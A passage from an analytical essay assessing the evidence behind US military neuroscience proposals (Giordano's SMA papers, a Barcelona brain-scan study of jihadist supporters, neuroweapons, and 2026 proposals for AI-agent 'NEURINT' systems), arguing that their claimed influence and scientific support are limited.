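Two years later, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (Hamid, Pretus and colleagues, 2019) reported on men who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The researchers spent 2014 and 2015 getting to know Barcelona's Pakistani community and surveyed 146 men. Forty-five of them endorsed militant jihad, approved of violence against civilians and said they were willing to advocate or use violence themselves, and thirty of those agreed to a brain scan.

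The researchers had first identified each man's sacred values, which were those he refused to give up for any material reward and held regardless of other people's opinions. One example was that nobody should ever caricature the Prophet Muhammad. In the scanner, each man rated from 1 to 7 how willing he was to fight and die for six sacred values and six others. The average was 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for the rest. When a value was sacred, the men also answered faster and showed less activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex that earlier studies had linked to deliberation and weighing downsides.

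That fits the idea that people don't bargain over sacred values, but it supports only half of the primer's account. No region was more active for sacred values than for ordinary ones. The researchers thought the amygdala and other emotional areas hadn't stood out because their method was probably not sensitive enough. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people compare the value of ordinary choices, rose with willingness to fight for sacred values, so the brain may not separate the two kinds of value as sharply as the primer suggests.

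It is also difficult to infer a thought from activity in a brain region. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where much of the difference appeared, is involved in weighing costs, but also in self-control, changes of attitude and handling conflicting information. Reduced activity there might mean that a man had stopped weighing costs, or that he had settled the question years ago and found it easy to answer. Hamid and colleagues accepted that sacred values might work as a shortcut of this kind. They ruled out some simpler explanations by adjusting for response time and, using follow-up ratings from 18 of the men, for emotion and familiarity.

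In a second experiment, the researchers showed the men made-up ratings, presented as the average opinion of Barcelona's Pakistani community. When the made-up rating was lower than a man's own, he tended to lower his own afterward, on both sacred and ordinary values. The men who shifted most on sacred values also showed more activity in the brain region that had been less active before. In the University of Michigan's *Looking at cognitive triggers for extremist violence through brain scans* (2019), Scott Atran, who co-authored the study, argued that attacking extremists' values or reasoning with them would achieve little, and that friends, family and people who share their values are better placed to talk them out of violence.

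This is sensible advice, but the experiment tested only a small part of it. The men gave their new ratings right after the scan, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. No friend or relative spoke to them, and no one in the experiment attacked their values or tried to reason with them. Contrary to Atran's claim, the scans don't "pretty much rule out posturing", because the study included no one known to be posturing. A man repeating a familiar slogan might also answer quickly and with little deliberation.

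Atran's research group has continued this work with prisoners. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) describes a study in 35 Spanish prisons, in which jihadists stayed committed to both their group and their values over an average of almost five years, while gang members became less attached to theirs. This supports the view that such commitments last, but it is evidence about what prisoners reported, not about their brains. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) still counts the Barcelona scans and a companion study, *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018), as the most direct evidence available about the brain. It also notes that both teams chose people for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to anyone else.

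### Why group differences don't identify dangerous people

The Barcelona researchers identified radicals through interviews and surveys before scanning them. They deliberately left out a comparison group of men without radical views because they wanted to know how the same person handles different values. Their results therefore can't show how a radical's brain differs from anyone else's.

Even a reliable difference between two groups may not help much in judging one person. Men are taller than women on average, but a person's height is a poor guide to their sex because the two groups overlap so much. Aggressive and peaceful people can overlap on a brain measure too, and the averages in a pooled analysis don't show how large the overlap is.

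Predicting who will commit political violence is much harder because so few people do. Suppose that 100 people in a population of a million will commit it, and that a test gives the right answer for 90% of them and for 90% of everyone else, which is better than any brain scan is known to do. The test would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 100,000.

| | Will commit violence | Will not | Total |
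|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags them | 90 | 99,990 | 100,080 |
| Test clears them | 10 | 899,910 | 899,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous people, but it also flags 99,990 peaceful people. Only about one in 1,100 of the people it flags is dangerous. Cutting the error rate for peaceful people from 10% to 1% would still leave 9,999 false alarms. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the test would have to wrongly flag only about one peaceful person in 11,000.

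The same test would do much better on a smaller group at higher risk. If investigators had a list of 1,000 people and 100 of them were dangerous, it would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 90 others. But ordinary investigation would first have to produce that list, much as fieldwork did in Barcelona.

To its credit, the 2013 volume says in its summary that there is "no highly accurate means of identifying individuals" likely to commit a violent act, whether impulsive or planned. Jordan Grafman and Pamela Blake, who wrote the chapter on brain regions and impulsive aggression, concluded that situations can be changed "much more easily" than such people can be identified. The 2017 primer softened this to "somewhat more easily". The arithmetic supports the stronger wording, at least about how hard it is to find the people. How easily anyone can change the context depends on the case,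 and a civil war is much harder to change than a recruiter's access to a chat room.

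## Where the reports went and who used them

The public record shows that the SMA papers circulated and received some endorsement and citation, but it shows no clear case in which Giordano's ideas changed how a military unit planned, trained or operated. Such a change would be the strongest sign of influence. Circulation is the weakest, because officials can forward a report with little effort. Endorsement by a senior officer, or citation by other authors who build on the work, falls in between. The weak experimental evidence for the ideas doesn't settle whether the papers had influence, because military organizations sometimes adopt ideas before anyone has shown that they work.

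### Circulation

The 2015 paper on ISIL reached at least one civilian department. That July, Wall, an official in the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security, forwarded SMA's announcement to the department's working group on countering violent extremism. The email later became public under freedom of information law. SMA's team had promoted the paper as unique in combining neuroscience with social and cultural explanations of terrorism, and Wall added only that he was forwarding the message on SMA's behalf. The email does not show whether the working group's members read the paper, joined the panel discussion or changed a program.

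SMA also spread the work through conferences and telephone briefings. Giordano and DiEuliis's *How Developments in Brain Science Afford Military Utility* (2017) was a teleconference on April 17, shortly after a sarin attack in Syria and the killing of Kim Jong-nam with the nerve agent VX. The two speakers discussed weapons that act on the nervous system and how governments might monitor and regulate research that could lead to them. Little of the announcement concerned deterring or persuading an opponent, which was the main subject of the earlier papers.

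In the same year, Giordano and five co-authors sent their NEURINT proposal to the National Academies, which had called for commentary while preparing a survey of social and behavioral science for national security, published in 2019. Other groups also responded, including the International Neuroethics Society (2017), which sent its views on nine topics, beginning with lie detection. A submission alone is not evidence that the survey committee used the ideas in it.

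### Endorsement

General Votel's foreword to the March 2016 volume (Votel and colleagues) is the most prominent endorsement, but he endorsed less than Giordano was proposing. He called for an "integrative, multi-disciplinary Bio-Psychosocial approach", the framework that Giordano and Chen set out a few pages later, but didn't mention neuroscience, the brain or deterrence. He named two benefits, looking after American personnel and having more empathy for the cultures and needs of allies. A commander could want both without believing that knowledge of the brain makes threats or messages more effective.

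Lieutenant General Kenneth Tovo, who led Army Special Operations Command, came closer to recommending a use. In his preface to the October 2016 volume, he wrote that its approaches were "ideally suited for Military Information Support Operations". But the volume also covered social networks, cyber defense and the mapping of narratives, and he didn't single out neuroscience either. The title pages list both generals as contributing authors, so their remarks are a sign of support from inside the project rather than an independent review.

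Defense agencies also sought out Giordano personally. According to the biographical note in Giordano and DiEuliis, he had been a senior fellow for biosecurity at US Special Operations Command and had sat on a DARPA panel on the ethical, legal and social issues of neuroscience. These appointments gave him access to people who could act on his advice. But they concerned biosecurity and ethics, so they are little evidence of whether anyone adopted his theory of deterrence.

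### Citation inside the program

The chapter in the March 2016 volume that sounds closest to practice is "Winning the Battle in Narrative Space Using Applied Neuroscience", by five soldiers from Army Special Operations Command. Its subtitle refers to "enhancing and modernizing" the process by which the Army produces psychological operations, so the people who would have to use the science evidently wanted it. But the subtitle describes only a goal, and writing for the same volume as Giordano doesn't show that the soldiers got the idea from him. Three of the five, Rafael Linera, Gregory Seese and Matthew Martin, also contributed to the October volume.

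That second volume builds openly on the first. According to its introduction, earlier papers had covered which sciences might be relevant, and this one would cover how to use them. Giordano's summary of the March paper comes next. This is the clearest citation of work he edited, but it came from people he already worked with. The October volume's editor, Jason Spitaletta, had written three chapters for the March paper and later co-wrote the NEURINT submission.

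Only two of the October volume's 18 chapter titles mention neuroscience. One chapter, on the neuroscience of influence, presents brain-scan responses to three advertisements urging people to stop smoking. The other draws on advertising research and includes measurements of how viewers' attention rose and fell during commercials for Adidas, Budweiser and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Both seem to draw more on research on persuasive messages than on neuroecology or NEURINT.

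In 2017, Strategic Multilayer Assessment published *A Cognitive Capabilities Agenda* after a year-long project for Special Operations Command on "gray zone" tactics, hostile moves that stop short of open war. The paper proposed that the military rewrite doctrine to include how operations affect people's thinking, fund research that commanders can use, build tools for analysis, and train the force. Giordano was not one of the ten contributors, but they included Hriar Cabayan, who had helped edit several of the neuroscience papers.

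None of the recommended actions mentions neuroscience. The contributors wanted teams of social scientists to collect data in the field, and named economics, social psychology, political science and sociology as the disciplines to draw on. Captain Joseph DiGuardo of the Joint Staff wrote in the foreword that deterrence and similar concepts "live in the brain", but he meant that they are mental, not physical, and he did not propose studying the brain.

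The agenda also treats deterrence as an unsolved problem. One of its three research questions is "What deters, who, when and how?" The contributors wrote that much deterrence scholarship rests on elegant assumptions with little empirical support, and they wanted to know how people of different cultures and ages respond to different threats. Giordano had asked much the same question. The agenda came out four years after SMA's volume on the neurobiology of aggression and deterrence, but Cabayan and the other contributors didn't present that work as an answer, or even as a promising source of one.

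### Signs of changed practice

A footnote to the agenda gives an example of a change in practice. In 2009, Ian McCulloh and Anthony Johnson, two Army majors who taught at West Point, deployed to Afghanistan with a course they had developed. It taught soldiers to use social network analysis, which maps the ties between people, against the groups that planted roadside bombs. They gave a pilot course at Bagram Air Base, and the training then spread through Afghanistan and Iraq. The Army was still teaching it in 2017.

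Giordano gave no such detail about the use of neuroscience. In the executive summary of the March 2016 volume, he wrote that neurocognitive approaches were being evaluated and were "in some cases iteratively employed" to assess, influence or deter people who threatened the United States. He did not name a unit, operation or method in that sentence. He referred readers to seven earlier SMA reports for a discussion of "if and how" the military could use these tools, although he had just described them as already in use in some cases.

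Seven months later, Giordano opened his chapter in the October volume with a similar passage, but wrote only that the approaches "may have utility". The next year's NEURINT paper cited only two research programs, TRUST and Narrative Networks, as "incipient uses" of similar methods. Paying for research is different from using its results, although a research program can produce something that soldiers later use.

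These statements could all be true if the 2016 sentence referred to something other than NEURINT, or to classified work. Classified use would explain the missing examples, but outside readers would then have no way to learn what the operators did or whether it helped.

The 2017 agenda gives some reason to doubt that such methods were used regularly with good results. Its contributors, two of whom came from Army Special Operations Command, concluded that the US military "is largely incapable of predictably influencing human behavior". They also suggested creating a new team to turn SMA's existing frameworks and planning tools into capabilities a command could use, together with a Defense Department office willing to test them in the field. Apparently much of SMA's work had not yet reached that stage.

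### The 2014 National Academies report

Giordano's other claim about influence concerns two National Academies reports, which he contrasted in *Weaponizing the brain*, a 2017 magazine article. In his account, the 2008 report found that brain science had military potential but was not yet wholly viable for operations. By 2014, he wrote, a later report had "concurred" with the SMA papers, and with a 2013 report by the Nuffield Council, a British bioethics body, that brain science was viable and "of definitive value" to the military. He considered the timeline important because it reflected how quickly the field was advancing.

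Giordano and his colleagues later described the 2014 report differently. In *Redefining Neuroweapons* (2020), DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano attributed it to the "same committee" as the 2008 report and wrote that the committee now considered several areas of neuroscience ready for operational use. In 2021, Giordano and DiEuliis again credited the 2008 committee and wrote that the new evaluation "reflected" the SMA papers. "Reflected" suggests more influence than "concurred", since two groups can agree without either having read the other's work.

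The committees were different, and so were their tasks. The Defense Intelligence Agency sponsored the National Research Council's 2008 report, *Emerging cognitive neuroscience and related technologies*, which identified research that intelligence agencies should watch, such as work on detecting people's psychological states and intentions.

The National Research Council's *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) began with a request from DARPA, some of whose programs had run into trouble over privacy. DARPA wanted a framework for thinking through the ethical, legal and social issues raised by new military technologies. The committee's formal task listed information technology, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as examples. The committee also heard from experts on several other subjects, including neuroscience.

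A report on ethics may well include a judgment about how useful a technology is, since there is little point in debating the ethics of something that will never work. But comparing the two reports can't show how much brain science changed between them, because they addressed different questions.

The dates also make it unlikely that Giordano's SMA work did much to shape the 2014 report. The last briefing the committee lists was on June 4, 2012, a month before his first SMA chapter came out. The committee kept working after that, and its members and staff also studied government reports, so they could have read an SMA paper. Giordano, DiEuliis and Cabayan are not listed among the committee members, briefers or reviewers. Jonathan Moreno, who later wrote with Giordano, was on the committee and had contributed to the 2008 report, which a different committee wrote.

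In their 2021 paper, Giordano and DiEuliis listed the products of brain science that were already "viable" for operations: microbes, toxins, drugs, devices and data. Some of these are old. They pointed out that German forces used amphetamines widely in the Second World War. Brain science can be viable in this sense, by supplying things an army can use, even if nobody ever learns to deter a government or dissuade a terrorist recruit by studying the brain.

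### From persuasion to neuroweapons

The 2020 article appeared in *PRISM*, a National Defense University journal. DeFranco and colleagues opened with the familiar concern that rivals could manipulate thought and behavior, but wrote mostly about biological threats. They worried that governments or private groups could use gene editing and nanotechnology to create agents that harm the nervous system. They thought these methods widen the gaps in the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

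They also warned about "neurodata", information about people's brains, genes and mental states. Someone could tamper with a person's records to change how others treated that person, or use the records to tailor an attack to an individual or group. DeFranco and colleagues recommended monitoring foreign laboratories, funding and recruitment of scientists more closely, and defining neuroweapons in terms that governments could revise as the science changed.

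None of the article's 52 notes cites an SMA white paper, though two of its three authors had written or edited many of those papers. This suggests that the earlier work on aggression and deterrence had little bearing on their new subject. Giordano's ideas also circulated through a blog run by the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. Three of the notes cite posts that he and DeFranco wrote for it in 2019.

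In the 2021 SMA paper, Giordano and DiEuliis, his closest collaborator, returned to influence operations. They urged the United States to develop a "fieldable and scalable" neurocognitive "toolkit" for psychological operations and other missions, but first wanted to establish the tools' capabilities and limits. Nine years after Giordano's first chapter for SMA, they still described such a toolkit as something to build.

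Much of the paper is about improving the performance of a country's own soldiers with drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain and direct links between brains and machines. The two authors noted that some experiments had found benefits from mild electrical stimulation but that other scientists had failed to reproduce them. They added that the effect depends heavily on the setting and the person's state of mind.

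### NEURINT with AI agents

Giordano now heads the center for strategic deterrence and the study of weapons of mass destruction at the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution. He published two essays there in the summer of 2026, each with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

In *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI* (2026), Giordano and Annett argued that AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make NEURINT practical. One agent would analyze political speeches, another a leader's psychology, and others cultural narratives, social media or research on stress. A supervising program would combine their findings into an assessment and update it as new information came in. The system would also maintain "cognitive digital twins", computer models of a person, organization or population that estimate the likelihood of each possible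 response to an event. Human analysts would interpret the results and remain responsible for decisions.

Giordano and Annett described these capabilities as "previously aspirational", which strongly suggests that no one had put the full NEURINT proposal into practice before. They wrote that it "can now be operationalized", but they reported no trial of the combined system, and their recommendations include creating a NEURINT center, developing the AI system and building validated digital twins.

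The proposal also contains less neuroscience than its name implies. Giordano and Annett listed 13 kinds of information that the system would use, including news in many languages, economic indicators, communications records and historical databases, and none of the 13 is a brain measurement. If such a system made good forecasts, the AI and the data might be the reason. To find out whether neuroscience contributed, researchers would have to run the system with and without the agent that handles brain research, and compare both sets of forecasts with what happened.

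In Strategic Multilayer Assessment's 2017 agenda, contributors had already complained that people doing this kind of modeling often presented results without saying how little field data lay behind them, which left military users with "misplaced confidence". Giordano and Annett proposed safeguards, including estimates of uncertainty, competing models and independent validation. These would help, provided the validation came before commanders began to rely on the twins.

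Giordano and Annett used "deterrence" broadly, to include breaking up an organization's cohesion and steering its scientists away from dangerous research. They also described retaliation after an attack as "deterrence by denial", but in standard usage the threat of retaliation is deterrence by punishment, and denial means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail. The difference matters to a planner because a government might use knowledge of an opponent's thinking differently in the two cases.

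Giordano wrote the second essay, *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace* (2026), with Robert Schmidle, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general who wrote the closing piece in SMA's 2013 volume on aggression. They reused the decision loop from DiEuliis and Giordano's primer but replaced "disposition" at the start with "biases", changing D-OODA-C to B-OODA-C. They argued that the brain predicts what it will encounter and compares new information with that prediction, so people more readily accept stories that fit what they already believe.

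Giordano and Schmidle acknowledged that researchers can't predict what a population will do by simply adding up findings about individuals, because brains differ and a crowd's behavior emerges from the way its members interact. They wrote that this difficulty, which the earlier papers had mostly ignored, had limited past attempts to apply neuroscience to whole populations. As a solution, they proposed "population neuroanalytics", in which AI would search large collections of biological, psychological and social data for patterns. They believe such methods are "reducing, if not overcoming" the difficulty, but the essay gives no example of such a pattern predicting a population's behavior better than existing methods did.

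Like the July essay, this one ends with requests. Giordano and Schmidle asked the Pentagon for a joint center, an intelligence program to follow foreign neurotechnology and a ten-year research portfolio. They also asked for "rigorous methodologies for measuring cognitive effects and evaluating operational outcomes". Without such measurements, a command would have trouble telling whether the methods it had tried worked.

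Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026), an outside assessment from the same year, is more restrained about the field as a whole. It is part of an annual review whose editor in chief, Herbert Lin, directed the 2014 National Academies study. *Neuroscience* reports "some progress" in treating addiction and degenerative brain diseases and in designing devices to restore vision. It also warns that popular interest far exceeds scientific understanding of the brain, and that this encourages exaggerated claims of imminent breakthroughs. The warning is about public discussion in general, not Giordano's essays. Still, the advances it singles out are medical, and involve patients whom doctors can examine and who want the treatment to work.
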